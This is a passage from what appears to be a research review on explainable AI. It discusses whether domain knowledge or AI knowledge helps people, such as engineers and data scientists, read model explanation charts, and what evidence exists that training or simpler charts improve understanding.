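### Can knowledge of AI replace knowledge of the domain?

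Knowledge of AI can only partly replace knowledge of the domain. It helps people read a chart and suspect problems in the data, such as duplicate columns or missing values that were filled in badly, though even data scientists missed most of these problems. An engineer needs domain knowledge to recognize that a motor is hot because of its load, or that a sensor gives false readings in wet weather.

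Experience with AI also seems to make people more sceptical of both good and bad advice, as in the antidepressant experiment. Among people predicting students' results, those with AI experience changed their predictions less often, even when the AI was right.

None of these experiments fully separates knowledge of the domain from knowledge of AI. Almost anyone knows something about incomes or university, so the practitioners had some domain knowledge. In the experiment on student results, participants who thought they knew more about the domain were no more or less likely to switch, but none of them worked in student support. A better test would give maintenance engineers and data scientists the same machine faults, with some explanations that are physically implausible and others whose weights are easy to misread. If the two kinds of knowledge work as they seem to, the engineers should catch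 more of the implausible explanations and the data scientists should misread fewer of the weights.

### Training in reading explanations

There is little evidence that training engineers to read explanations helps when neither knowing the domain nor knowing AI is enough alone. The data scientists in the 2020 survey had a tutorial on the charts, but at most 5.6% could accurately say what the score on any one chart's axis meant. The marking was strict, since repeating the axis label did not count as accurate, but about half showed no understanding at all. In the experiment on student results, participants saw an example of a bar chart beforehand and had instructions beside every chart, but the bar charts still misled experienced people.

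These results show that written instructions are not enough, but they do not show whether instructions help, because nobody compared people who had them with people who did not. Ehsan and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a more active kind of training in which people practise on cases where the numbers are wrong or meaningless.

Simplifying the explanation has slightly better support. The 2020 survey randomly assigned people to GAM or SHAP charts, and those given GAM charts read them more accurately and with less effort. But in the 2024 experiment the two groups scored almost the same (44.2% and 42.4%), so easier-to-read charts do not always lead to better answers about the model.

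*Can AI Help Explain AI?* tries a third approach, in which a language model writes a guide to each heatmap. The paper measures whether people feel that they understand and trust the result, but these feelings don't reliably indicate actual understanding. In the 2020 survey, people who were more confident that they understood the charts read them more accurately (*r* = 0.49), but in the 2024 experiment, people who were more confident in their answers were right less often (*r* = −0.25).

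A trial of training would therefore have to score engineers' decisions both when the AI's advice is right and when it is wrong. Practising on faulty explanations might teach engineers to distrust all explanations, which would raise *W* but lower *R*.
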